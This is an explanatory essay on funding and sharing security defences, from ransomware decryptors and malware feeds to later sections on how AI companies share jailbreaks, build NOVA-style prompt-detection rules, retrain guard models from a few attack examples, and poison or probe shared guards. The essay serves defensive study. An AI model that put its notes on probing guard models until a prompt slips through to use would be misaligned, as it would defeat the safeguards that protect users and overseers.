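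Four separate groups found the Rhysida flaw, and one publication ended the secret for all of them. Secrecy is a weakest-link good because it lasts only as long as every finder keeps quiet. Announcements by others also ended Emsisoft's quiet work on CryptoDefense and DarkSide. The company that publishes gets the publicity, while publication harms future victims and researchers who were already helping victims. Coordination is also awkward, because a team that warns others not to publish has to let more people in on the secret.

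#### The REvil key

The FBI once withheld a key for a different reason, to avoid warning a gang about an operation it was planning against them. In July 2021 the REvil gang attacked customers of Kaseya, a Florida software company, and hit between 800 and 1,500 businesses. The FBI had obtained a key that could unlock the victims' files but held it back for nearly three weeks, according to a letter from the House Oversight Committee (2021). The gang went offline before the operation could begin.

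At the committee's hearing, Vorndran compared the decision to choosing a slow treatment that eradicates a disease over a quick one that does not. He also said the FBI had needed time to test software written by criminals, in case it opened new holes in victims' systems. Chris Inglis, the national cyber director, argued that acting at once might have let the gang escape and keep its access to other companies, while waiting too long would have left too many victims. Vorndran was not prepared to answer when asked whether the FBI had estimated what the delay cost businesses.

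Quiet helpers such as Emsisoft rescue some victims while they wait. The FBI's approach rescued nobody in those weeks, so it could do good only if the operation succeeded. When Kaseya got the key on 21 July, it did not know how many of its 54 infected clients could still use it, according to Packet Storm's *FBI reportedly withheld ransomware key from business for 3 weeks*. A late release can still be very useful. Dissent (2021) reports in *Free REvil ransomware master decrypter released for past victims* that in September Bitdefender and a police partner published a decryptor for files that REvil had locked before 13 July. By Bitdefender's count, this tool helped more than 1,500 companies.

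### How long a flaw has to last

Whether Wosar or Bitdefender is right depends mainly on the share of victims that quiet help reaches and how long the gang takes to fix the flaw. In a hypothetical case, a strain has 40 existing victims and gains 10 more each month. If researchers publish a decryptor, it rescues 80% of the existing victims, or 32, but no later ones, because the gang fixes the flaw at once. If they help victims quietly, they reach 25% of both existing and new victims until the gang fixes the flaw.

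After t months, quiet help has rescued 0.25 × (40 + 10t) victims, or 10 + 2.5t. Publishing rescues 32, so quiet help rescues more victims only if the flaw survives for more than 8.8 months.

The answer is very sensitive to reach:

| Share of victims that quiet help reaches | Months the flaw must survive |
|---|---|
| 10% | 28 |
| 20% | 12 |
| 25% | 8.8 |
| 50% | 2.4 |

If quiet helpers heard only of the attacks the FBI sees, their reach would be at or below the 20% row. Emsisoft also finds victims through forums, insurers and response firms, so its reach may be higher, but nobody knows the total number of victims well enough to be sure.

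In general, the break-even time is (E/N) × (p/r − 1), where E is the number of existing victims, N the number of new ones each month, p the share that publication rescues and r the share that quiet help reaches. In the example, E is four months of new victims. DarkSide's mistake was only about two months old when Bitdefender published, so E was probably closer to two months of new victims. With the same percentages, the break-even time would then be 4.4 months. Secrecy makes most sense for a new flaw in a fast-growing strain, because most of the people who could benefit are not victims yet.

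Quiet helpers can also publish their tool once the gang has fixed the flaw, as Avast did with its Rhysida tool after the Korean paper. Suppose that one in five of the victims they missed still has the locked files by then and finds the tool. Most of the others will have paid, rebuilt their systems or given up. Quiet help followed by publication would then rescue 40% of all victims, and the break-even time in the original example would fall from 8.8 months to 4. This calculation counts all victims equally, though a single fuel pipeline may matter more than dozens of small offices.

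### When openness is costly

The example assumes that a published defence becomes useless against new attacks, but many defences keep some of their value after attackers have studied them. If the published tool still protected 10% of new victims, quiet help would take 14.7 months to catch up, and at 20% it would take 44 months. At 25%, the share of victims that quiet help reaches, it would never catch up.

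Publishing a defence does the most harm when it depends on the attacker's ignorance, and the least when it works even if fully known. The harm is close to its greatest for a decryptor that exploits a programming mistake the gang has not yet fixed. Publishing a decryptor for an abandoned strain does almost no harm. The same is largely true of one that police build from seized keys, if the gang already knows it has lost its servers. An offline backup restores files even if the criminals know it exists. Good encryption also works when its methods are public, as long as the key stays secret.

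How long attackers remain unaware of a flaw in their ransomware depends on what they can inspect and how skilled they are. *Dual-use Research in Ransomware Attacks*, by Genç and Lenzini, describes two programmers who published ransomware that they said was for education. Both programs had flaws that made it possible to recover the encrypted files. The first programmer released all the code of his program, HiddenTear. Criminals copied it, and some later versions no longer had the flaw. The second kept the encryption part of his program, CryptoTrooper, closed, and unskilled copiers could not fix its flaw.

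Unlike decryptors, defences that recognise attacks cannot help past victims, so their value depends on what they still catch once attackers know about them. For example, an attacker can test prompts against a downloaded guard model until one gets through, but the model may still stop people who do not make that effort.

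## Malware signatures and vulnerability lists: what happens when the main payer leaves

A list of malware signatures goes out of date much faster than a decryptor, which stays useful as long as someone has files locked by the ransomware it was built for. Criminals keep releasing malware that isn't on the list, so someone has to pay for new entries every day. For several of the free services that defenders rely on most, one company or government has paid most of the cost.

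### From a sample to an update

A signature starts with a sample, which is a copy of a suspicious file. Samples come from customers' computers, from members of the public and from honeypots, which are decoy machines that researchers leave open to attack. An analyst runs the sample on an isolated computer, watches what it does and compares its code with earlier samples from the same family. The analyst then looks for something the whole family shares and ordinary programs lack.

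The simplest signature is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entire file. It almost never causes a false alarm, but changing a single byte of the file defeats it. Many analysts therefore write rules in YARA, a free pattern-matching tool that began at the scanning service VirusTotal. This harmless example finds an imaginary test file:

```
rule Harmless_Test_File
{
    strings:
        $a = "this is a harmless test file"
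        $b = "teapot-4711"
    condition:
        filesize < 100KB and $a and $b
}
```

The rule matches any file smaller than 100 kilobytes that contains both phrases. It still works if the file's author changes everything else, but changing one letter of either phrase defeats it. It would also match a short email that quoted both phrases. Before publishing a real rule, analysts run it over a large collection of clean files, because a rule that mistakes part of an operating system for malware can disable thousands of computers. Scanners then download the rule with their next update, and the analysts correct or withdraw it if users report false alarms.

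Attackers can also test their programs against a public list, so the best rules describe parts of a program that its author would find hard to rewrite. The same applies to patterns that recognise jailbreak prompts.

### Who makes the free feeds

ClamAV is an open-source virus scanner that is common on mail servers. Researchers at the network equipment company Cisco maintain the scanner and its free signature list. Another project, abuse.ch, which began in Switzerland, publishes malware samples and the addresses of malicious servers, many of them from volunteers. In 2025 it began to require a free account key for automated queries, so the project can see who downloads the most data.

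The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit founded in 2004, scans billions of internet addresses a day and tells network owners which of their machines are infected or exposed. It also runs sinkholes, harmless servers that infected machines connect to instead of a criminal's control server. In a March 2020 appeal, Shadowserver said it sent free daily reports to 107 national response teams and more than 4,600 network owners, who together covered over 90% of the internet. The work took 1,340 servers and a collection of 1.2 billion malware samples.

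Shadowserver estimated that running its American operation for the rest of 2020 would cost at least $1.7 million. That is roughly $6,000 a day counted from its appeal, or $8,000 a day counted from late May, when the last of its donated American staff were due to leave. If the work stopped for a month, every reader of its reports would miss that month's new infections.

### VirusTotal's contribution rule

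VirusTotal, which Google owns, runs a suspicious file through many companies' antivirus scanners and shows each verdict. Anyone can use the website for free, and the antivirus companies get new samples in return for supplying their scanners. Security companies can also collect the verdicts automatically. By 2016, a growing number of start-ups were doing so without giving anything back, according to The Register (2016). Raimund Genes, chief technology officer of the antivirus company Trend Micro, claimed that some small firms had stopped maintaining signatures and used VirusTotal's data instead (Infosecurity Magazine, *VirusTotal Changes T&Cs to Stop Abuses*).

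Copying also makes the verdicts less informative. Agreement among ten scanners is strong evidence about a file if ten teams examined it, but much weaker evidence if nine scanners copied the tenth's verdict. One false alarm can then spread through the industry and look like a consensus.

VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* (4 May 2016) announced that scanning companies had to add their own scanner to the public site to receive other companies' verdicts automatically. New scanners also needed a certification or independent reviews that followed an industry body's testing standards. VirusTotal repeated its advice that companies should not copy each other's signatures without checking them.

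The public website stayed free, so the rule turned only the automated feed into a club good, available to companies that contributed a scanner. For a total-effort good, this requirement works better than a cash fee because each new scanner makes the verdicts more useful to everyone. It also suited the established antivirus companies, since most of them already supplied their scanners and the change mainly affected newer rivals, as Genes wrote in *All in for security*, an article endorsing the policy. Trend Micro competed with those rivals, so it had a commercial reason to approve.

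Some products had nothing suitable to contribute. On a security forum, a user called Ray Redbad wrote that WinAntiRansom relied on AI and lists of approved programs and had no conventional scanner. Its developer reportedly said that Google cut it off without notice and would not sell it access. This is a second-hand account of one small product, but it points to a weakness in contribution rules, which can exclude a newcomer that is willing to pay as well as companies that only want to take without contributing.

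### Shadowserver after Cisco

At the end of February 2020, Cisco told the Shadowserver Foundation that it could no longer be the foundation's main backer, as it had been for more than 15 years. Cisco declined to explain the decision to Krebs on Security (2020), but said it supported turning Shadowserver into an industry alliance with many contributors.

Cisco had provided staff and a building as well as money, so Shadowserver stood to lose all three. Four of the seven American staff Cisco had provided left immediately, and the other three were due to go on 26 May. Shadowserver also had to move its servers out of their data centre by 26 May, though it later extended that deadline to the end of August. The move would cost $400,000, bringing the total it needed for 2020 to $2.1 million. No More Ransom also runs on donated staff time and hosting, but it gets them from several organisations.

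The money arrived over about six months, early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The table combines the sums in IPS News' *Shadowserver, an Internet Guardian, Finds a Lifeline*, a reprint of a WIRED article from May 2020, with the later gift in Shadowserver's *Fundraising Update* (2020).

| Giver | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Avast, an antivirus company | $500,000 | 2020 |
| Craig Newmark Philanthropies | $400,000 | One-off |
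| Internet Society, a nonprofit | $400,000 | One-off |
| Trend Micro | $600,000 | Three years |
| HDR Global Trading, a cryptocurrency company | $400,000 | Four years |
| Companies and response teams that use the data | Over $250,000 | Each year |
| Individuals and small businesses | About $45,000 | Not stated |

If the multi-year gifts are spread evenly, these sums come to about $1.9 million for 2020. More than two-thirds of that came from three one-year gifts. The pledges that continued into 2021 were worth about $550,000 a year, less than a third of what Shadowserver had needed to run its American services for the rest of 2020. In September the foundation announced it had reached its target, but warned that the money would pay only for a "bare bones" operation and that it still needed sponsors.

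Olson's theory fits the users' behaviour well. Split equally among the 107 response teams and 4,600 network owners, the $2.1 million would have come to about $450 each. Few network owners would notice that sum, yet for years almost none had needed to pay it because Cisco did. Even in the emergency, yearly pledges from users made up about an eighth of the total. Avast and Trend Micro also benefited from the foundation's data, and Avast had exchanged malware samples with it for years, so some of the larger donors were users with unusually high stakes.

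Shadowserver chose not to charge for its reports. "We don't think people should have to pay to be told they're victims", said David Watson, a longtime member of its European branch. Instead it offered voluntary invoices, which any recipient could ask for and pay while the reports stayed free for everyone else. The invoices were very popular, according to an early update from Shadowserver, probably because many organisations have budgets for services but not for donations. Some of the first large funding offers came with conditions that might have compromised the foundation's independence, and it spent a couple of weeks working out which ones it could accept.

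Service barely suffered, and the longest planned interruption was for the move itself, from 14 to 18 August, when Shadowserver's *News & Insights* said all reports would stop. The way the foundation was run changed more. Its founder, Richard Perlotto, called the arrangement under Cisco a "black box" and said the next step was to give the community a say in governance. An alliance of contributors was to provide the long-term funding. This is safer than relying on Cisco, but it takes more work, because engineers who had never needed to raise funds now have to do so every year.

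### The CVE contract

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known software flaw its own number, such as CVE-2024-43573 for a flaw in a Microsoft product. Software makers, scanning tools and system administrators can then all use the same number for the same flaw. By April 2025 the programme had assigned more than 274,000 numbers (Paganini, 2025, *CISA’s 11-Month extension ensures continuity of MITRE’s CVE Program*). Many software companies, research organisations and public agencies assign numbers in their own areas, but the American nonprofit MITRE runs the central system alone, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is its only funder.

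On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its contract to run the CVE vulnerability list would expire the next day. According to Krebs on Security's *Funding expires for key cyber vulnerability database* (2025), existing entries would stay online, but MITRE would stop adding new ones. Tools that manage patches and track threats around the world depend on those entries. That night CISA used an option to extend the contract by 11 months. Funding never lapsed, according to CVE board member Tod Beardsley in runZero's *CVE Marches On* (2025).

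The alarm lasted about a day, but by then others had started preparing to replace the programme. Some of its board members announced a nonprofit CVE Foundation, arguing that a global resource should not depend on a single government (Nextgov/FCW, *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse*, 2025). Luxembourg's computer incident response centre launched GCVE, a decentralised numbering scheme (The Stack, *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis*). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, later launched its own scheme, and the security company VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the system faltered.

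A second vulnerability numbering scheme can make the first less useful, whereas a second decryptor for the same ransomware strain is merely redundant. If half the world's software makers use one list and half use another, administrators have to work out which entries describe the same flaw, and they may patch one and miss its duplicate. A rival scheme avoids most of this harm if it includes the CVE number alongside its own, and does the most harm if laws or contracts require only the new number. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that European stakeholders have discussed changing the EU's Cyber Resilience Act to refer to an ENISA identifier instead of CVE.

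#### Safer money, little more openness

By early 2026, CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract. Pete Allor, a co-founder and board member of the CVE Foundation, told CSO Online that the programme used to compete for whatever was left in CISA's budget, but that he understood it now had a protected place. The foundation began to reconsider its plans, since, as Allor suggested, it could work with the existing programme instead of fighting for control.

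The contract's price and terms are secret, even from the board. One member repeatedly asked to see the contract, and MITRE refused on legal grounds. The board mostly gives advice, while MITRE makes the final decisions. Users can be more confident that someone will pay, but they cannot tell whether the money is enough or what MITRE has promised to do with it. The protected budget line also depends on CISA, which has been through budget cuts, staff losses and more than a year without a Senate-confirmed director. In October its head of vulnerability response, Lindsey Cerkovnik, was about to leave after nearly six years (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*). Cerkovnik held one of CISA's three seats on the CVE board.

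Some members of Congress want to put the programme into law. Under their amendment to the annual defence bill, money for CVE would no longer expire at the end of each financial year, and the programme could accept voluntary contributions from abroad. In exchange, the US government would take formal control. CISA would replace MITRE as the programme's operating authority, and CISA's director would appoint the rotating members of a board capped at 15. Beardsley (2026), who worked at CISA before joining the security company runZero, welcomed a board with real power to demand better data from the operator, but worried that open American control might lead other countries to build their own systems. On 30 June 2026 the House of Representatives voted down the procedural rule for debating the defence bill, so members did not vote on the amendment. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *A key cybersecurity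 system is getting a closer look from Congress* that by August officials were warning that rigid rules could make it harder for the programme to adapt.

The workload has grown, partly because AI tools now find so many flaws. The programme had published more than 67,000 entries by mid-September 2026 and expected 96,000 by the end of the year (O'Flaherty, 2026, *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*). In September, CISA also published a plan to make entries more accurate and improve governance. Outside experts were sceptical, partly because CISA had not released the baseline figures that would show whether quality was improving (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). A budget that was adequate in 2024 may no longer be enough, and outsiders can't check without seeing the contract.

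### MS-ISAC and the price of membership

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), part of the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, helps US state, local, tribal and territorial governments prevent and respond to cyberattacks. Federal money had long let public bodies, including small towns and school districts, join for free. The federal agreement ended on 30 September 2025, and with no new sponsor, MS-ISAC began charging for membership.

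Dues give the centre an income that no single payer can withdraw, but the members who drop out are likely to be those with the least money and the fewest alternatives. Suppose a centre costs $600,000 a year to run and serves 100 large cities, which would each pay up to $10,000 a year, and 900 small towns, which would each pay up to $500. An equal fee of $600 drives out every town. The cities then have to pay $6,000 each, which is still less than the most they would pay, so the centre survives. But the towns have lost a service worth a total of $450,000 a year to them, and the centre has saved almost nothing.

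Fees that rise with size work better. If cities pay $3,300 and towns $300, the centre collects the same $600,000 and everybody is better off as a member than outside. But what a town would pay is a poor measure of what it has at stake, because a town with no technical staff may suffer badly from an attack and still have no money budgeted for membership. When it leaves, the remaining members lose its reports of the attacks it sees. A state government could avoid both problems by paying for all of its towns. This would bring back some dependence on a single payer, though each state would be deciding only for itself.

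With voluntary invoices like Shadowserver's, such a town would stay on the list, but income would be less certain. Voluntary invoices suit a service whose costs a few large donors can mostly cover. Compulsory dues are easier to defend where no such donors exist, or where the service includes individual help, such as incident response, which takes staff time away from other members.

MS-ISAC was still running in September 2026, when the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot with OpenAI. Participants, including MS-ISAC members, will use OpenAI's technology to find, rank and help fix weaknesses in their systems. OpenAI said it wanted to reach smaller and under-resourced teams, which dues are most likely to exclude. The pilot is also due to produce guidance and lessons for other public bodies. Anyone could keep using these if they are published freely, but participants may have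 to pay to keep using the models after the pilot.

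## Sharing attack prompts: public rules and closed exchanges between AI companies

AI developers can share jailbreaks much as antivirus companies share malware samples, but a malicious prompt is harder to fingerprint than a malicious file. Changing the wrong instruction breaks a program, so related malware tends to have some code in common. An attacker can reword a prompt much more freely, as long as the underlying request stays the same. If ten words in a sentence each have two good synonyms, there are 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, ways to write it, even without translating it or placing it in a story. A lasting signature therefore has to be based on the prompt's meaning.

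Prompts are also riskier to share than malware rules, which only describe an attack. Anyone who reads a working jailbreak can use it by pasting it into a chat window. Some defenders still publish detection rules and even prompts, while the largest AI companies exchange them privately.

### NOVA's three layers

Security teams have long shared indicators of compromise (IOCs), which are traces of a break-in such as a malicious file or network address. The security researcher Thomas Roccia argued in *Why Prompts Are the New IOCs You Didn't See Coming* (2025) that prompts now belong on the list. Published reports described criminals misusing models such as Claude for fraud and malware, but gave few details that other defenders could search for. Roccia's answer was NOVA, a free tool whose rules resemble those of the malware scanner YARA. This simplified, harmless rule could protect a restaurant's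 chatbot:

```
rule Secret_Soup_Recipe
{
    keywords:
        $words = /secret soup recipe/i
    semantics:
        $meaning = "tell me how the house soup is made" (0.6)
    llm:
        $judge = "Is this prompt trying to obtain the soup recipe?"
    condition:
        keywords.$words or semantics.$meaning or llm.$judge
}
```

The first layer looks for exact words. The second turns the prompt and the sample sentence into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and matches if their similarity reaches a threshold, here 0.6. The third puts the question to a language model.

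| Layer | Cost per prompt | Likely misses | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | Almost nothing | Any rewording | People quoting the phrase |
| Similarity of meaning | Running a small model | Disguised or indirect requests | Innocent questions about soup |
| Judgement by a language model | A delay, and usually a fee | Prompts written to mislead the judge | Requests that only sound suspicious |

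Suppose a chatbot gets a million harmless prompts a day and each of the three layers wrongly flags 1% of them, independently of the others. A rule that needs only one layer to match raises nearly 30,000 false alarms a day. Requiring all three cuts that to about one, but lets an attacker escape the rule by changing a keyword. An operator could save money by running the language model only on prompts that the cheaper layers flag, but rewordings those layers miss would then never reach the model. Using a language model also makes a shared rule less predictable, because users with different models can get different verdicts on the same prompt.

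dogesec, a maker of threat-intelligence software, considered storing malicious prompts as literal text to match. It decided to keep the whole NOVA rule instead, because an exact match was too brittle. Another open-source security tool, skill-veil, downloads NOVA's public rules when a user installs it. Such users leave little trace on the project's own page, where interest looked modest in early 2026. Nova Hunting, the project's home on the code-sharing site GitHub, showed 274 stars (users' bookmarks) for a scanner built on NOVA and 88 for the core engine. The rule collection had just one, although it is the part that most needs outside contributors. Roccia also runs PromptIntel, a catalogue of malicious prompts that can serve as raw material for new rules.

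Nobody appears to have published a test of NOVA's accuracy, and its developers warn users to expect bugs. The closest evidence is an earlier experiment with similar techniques.

### How far one example goes

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) noted that hackers often break new jailbreak defences within hours of release. They therefore measured how well a system can recover after seeing a few successful attacks, rather than trying to build a perfect defence. They used six known jailbreak methods against three language models, each with a guard model that screened incoming prompts.

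For each method, another language model wrote 1,000 prompts that imitated the observed examples but asked for different harmful things. The researchers then used the examples and imitations to adapt five defences, which they tested on new prompts that used the same methods or unseen variants of them. They also checked how often each system refused ordinary requests that people had sent to ChatGPT.

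Retraining the guard model was the best defence. With only one example of each method, it cut the success rate of same-method attacks by 99.6% and that of unseen variants by 93.6%, while refusals of ordinary requests barely rose. Text patterns (the counterpart of NOVA's keywords) and a classifier based on similarity of meaning also worked well against the same methods, but lost much more of their effect on variants. A guard retrained without the imitations let through 12% of attacks across both tests, compared with about 1.3% for one retrained with all 1,000.

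These results suggest that sharing takes little effort. A company that discovers a new method could send its rivals a single prompt, and each could generate imitations and retrain its own guard. The first example of a new method is far more useful than the fiftieth. Unfortunately, an attacker who obtains that example can also use a language model to generate imitations.

The experiment assumed that someone would notice a successful jailbreak, which is hard if the attacker keeps quiet. It also used variants fixed in advance, so no attacker could probe the updated guard and try again. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the system learns might find ways around it. They add that rapid response suits harms that build up over many conversations. It would come too late to prevent a disaster that a single answer could cause.

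#### From the laboratory to live traffic

Later work has addressed some of these gaps. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) tested a standard guard model and a defence that looks up stored safety rules against two attack programs that revise their prompts after each failure. Both defences became much less reliable. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that keeps updating its knowledge of attacks and achieved an F1 score of 95.8%. F1 combines the share of attacks a system catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

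The most practical test comes from Sangfor, a Chinese security company. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor updates a guard model that screens its customers' live traffic. After staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples, language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training prompts, and the system retrains the guard and tests it before release. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on attacks in a language that was rare in the training data of the models that write the prompts.

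Companies could collect the required 30 examples faster by pooling what they see. A company that sees three examples of a new attack each week needs ten weeks to collect 30, while ten such companies that share everything need one week. For rare attacks, collecting the examples could easily take longer than the update itself.

A malicious contributor could also poison a shared pool by labeling harmless prompts as attacks, which would train everyone's guard to block ordinary customers. Sangfor keeps a person at the start of each update partly to make poisoning harder, and a pool with anonymous contributors would need at least as much checking. Contributors may disagree about what counts as harmful. One of Sangfor's new categories was misinformation about territorial sovereignty, which a Chinese company and a Taiwanese newspaper would probably define differently.

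Sangfor published nine test sets covering six of the threats, so other developers can check whether their own guards have the same weaknesses. The updated guard remains part of its commercial product. This division makes sense for a company that sells protection, but a competitor that fails the tests still has to build its own fix.

### The Frontier Model Forum's private exchange

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit that leading AI developers founded in 2023. In March 2025, all of its members signed an agreement to share three categories of information, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The first covers weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks, and the second covers attempts to break into or manipulate models. The third covers capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

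The members have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. They have also used the exchange to develop test data and guidance for prompts with both legitimate and dangerous uses in biology and cybersecurity. The forum does not say how many jailbreaks members shared or how quickly anyone acted on them. As a commenter pointed out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, the text of the agreement is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the forum enforces it.

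In economic terms, the exchange is a club good. Restricting access is easier to justify here than for most defences, because publishing a working jailbreak before developers have fixed it would let attackers use it immediately. A small group can also agree on what to keep secret more easily than the researchers who independently found the flaw in the Rhysida ransomware could.

Members of a closed exchange can still free ride, though. Unlike VirusTotal's contribution rule, the forum's agreement leaves sharing voluntary, so a member could in principle take much more than it gives. Members do have some reason to share. A jailbreak reveals little about how a company builds its models, and a public scandal at one developer can damage trust in all of them. But a company that shares a jailbreak also shows rivals where its own safeguards are weak.

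The forum's director told Congress in June that its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, isn't a member, and neither is any Chinese developer. The many smaller companies that run open-weight models on their own servers aren't members either, and they have to find their own safeguards. They may need outside examples most, since they see the fewest attacks themselves. The forum plans a trial of sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of the most advanced models. That would still leave out most of the companies that use those models.

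Member companies could help outsiders by keeping the raw jailbreaks among themselves and releasing defences made from them. A guard model retrained on the jailbreaks reveals less than the prompts themselves, although attackers can still test against it. The forum says it wants to share with the wider safety community tools that are too sensitive to publish, which suggests vetted access instead of open downloads.

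### The unfinished AI-ISAC

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a broader exchange, an AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC), which would circulate warnings about AI security threats among companies that run critical infrastructure. Existing centres such as MS-ISAC serve a particular sector or type of organisation, and an AI-ISAC would be the first for a single technology, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It could warn a bank or a power company about a new attack that an AI developer had seen, which the Frontier Model Forum's exchange between developers is not set up to do.

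In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said a draft plan was still passing between agencies and had no timetable. Andersen wanted to get the design right so that industry would not later feel a need for "a separate, parallel group". A second group would split the pooled attack data, and each exchange would have data on only some of the attacks unless they shared with each other.

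The government has set up other bodies instead. In July the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about vulnerabilities, as Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported. In October the White House added an AI task force, with subcommittees on infrastructure, incident reporting and law enforcement. CISA, one of the agencies closest to infrastructure operators, has no visible role in the task force. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that CISA's absence could make working with those operators harder. The AI-ISAC itself did not appear to have opened by early December 2026.

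### Legal protection with an expiry date

A company that shares an attack prompt helps mainly its competitors, so even a small legal risk can outweigh the benefit to the company itself. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces that risk. It allows companies to share defensive measures and signs of cyber threats with each other and with the government, and protects them from some lawsuits over this sharing. It also exempts such exchanges from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

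Congress has let the act lapse at least twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). A September 2026 law extended it only to 11 December. On 8 December, House leaders introduced a stopgap spending bill that would extend it again, as Matishak (2026) reported in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*. The Trump administration wants a multi-year renewal, and banks, utilities and other industries have asked for protection until 2035, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, who insists that a long-term renewal include a free-speech provision, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Paul is due to stop chairing the responsible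 committee when Democrats take control of the Senate next year.

Sharing does not become illegal when the act lapses, but cautious companies may have their lawyers review each exchange. If Sangfor can retrain a guard within a day, a two-week legal review would take up most of the time between discovering an attack and stopping it.

Even when the act is in force, it doesn't clearly cover every jailbreak. A prompt that makes an AI agent leak a customer database looks like an ordinary cyber threat, but one that makes a chatbot explain how to build a weapon may not, because nobody is breaking into a computer system. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) has called for clearer protections for responsible sharing.

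#### The antitrust suit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down AI development, which would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The main evidence is a set of public statements made on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown and leaders of the other three companies responded favourably.

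Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the companies did not need to wait for one before starting work.

The suit is about the pace of development. Exchanging jailbreaks is much easier to defend, because a better guard gives customers a safer product, while a slowdown arguably gives them less. The exchange becomes risky if the conversation moves from attacks to release dates, prices or what every company's model will refuse to do. If membership stays closed, a smaller rival could also argue that the biggest developers were denying it information it needed to compete. Opening the Frontier Model Forum's exchange to more companies would weaken that argument but increase the risk of leaks.

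Regulators could remove some of the uncertainty without a formal exemption by publishing guidance on which exchanges are safe. Issuing guidance is quicker than passing a law, but it would mainly describe what the regulators intend to do. Private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers could still sue, and only Congress or the courts can rule out such suits.

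## Open-weight guard models: what AI companies give away and what they keep

A developer can respond to a new jailbreak by updating a guard model. Meta, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, IBM, Alibaba and Mistral have published guard models that anyone can download and run. The companies rarely release all the data and detailed policies behind these models, and OpenAI keeps a stronger version for its own products.

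### Before and after the main model

A chatbot can run one guard model before its main model and another after it. The first labels each message from a user, and if the label is "harmful", the application can refuse without running the main model. The second labels the main model's answer, because a harmless question can still get a harmful answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a question about pesticide toxicity whose answer, several paragraphs in, begins to explain how to make the chemical.

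Most chatbots display an answer while they are still generating it, so a guard model that waits for the full answer before checking it may flag text that the user has already read. HaloGuard 2.0, from the company Astroware AI, scores each token (a word or part of a word) as it appears, so the application can stop the answer partway through.

An early version of HaloGuard 2.0 based its labels mostly on the question rather than the answer. In 98% of the harmful answers in its training data, the harm began with the first token, so the question alone usually predicted the label. When its developers gave it a safe and an unsafe answer to the same question, it got only 13.9% of the pairs right. They then trained it on 106,043 more answers, including harmful ones, about half of which began harmlessly. Its average F1 score, which rewards both catching harm and avoiding false alarms, rose from 72.8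 to 83.6 on six English tests.

### Fixed categories or a written policy

Meta released the first Llama Guard in December 2023 as part of a project to "level the playing field for developers" (Meta's words, quoted by Willison in *Announcing Purple Llama*). It sorted messages into risk categories it learned from labelled examples. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, puts the number of examples at 13,997.

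OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a guard model trained on labelled examples never sees the rules the labellers followed. The model has to infer them from what the harmful examples have in common. It is fast and cheap to run, but changing the rules means retraining it, often on new examples.

OpenAI released its alternative, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025 after testing it with partners including ROOST, a nonprofit for online safety tools. Users supply a written policy with each message. According to OpenAI's model card, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the larger of the two versions has 117 billion parameters, uses 5.1 billion of them for each token and fits on a single data-centre graphics chip.

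Suppose a video-game forum wants to find posts about cheating, one of the uses OpenAI suggests. Its policy bans posts that offer, request or explain cheating software, but allows complaints about cheaters and appeals against bans. A player then posts: "I got banned for an aimbot I never used. Which ones does the detector miss, so I can prove it wasn't me?" (An aimbot is a program that aims for the player.)

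The forum's software sends the policy and the post to the guard, which first writes out its reasoning: the opening sentence is an appeal, which the policy allows, but the user then asks for the names of working cheats, which the policy bans. The guard returns the label "violation" along with this reasoning. The forum's own software then handles the post, for example by holding it for a moderator. If the moderator thinks the post is harmless, the forum can add a line to the policy about players defending themselves, and the guard will apply it to the next post without retraining.

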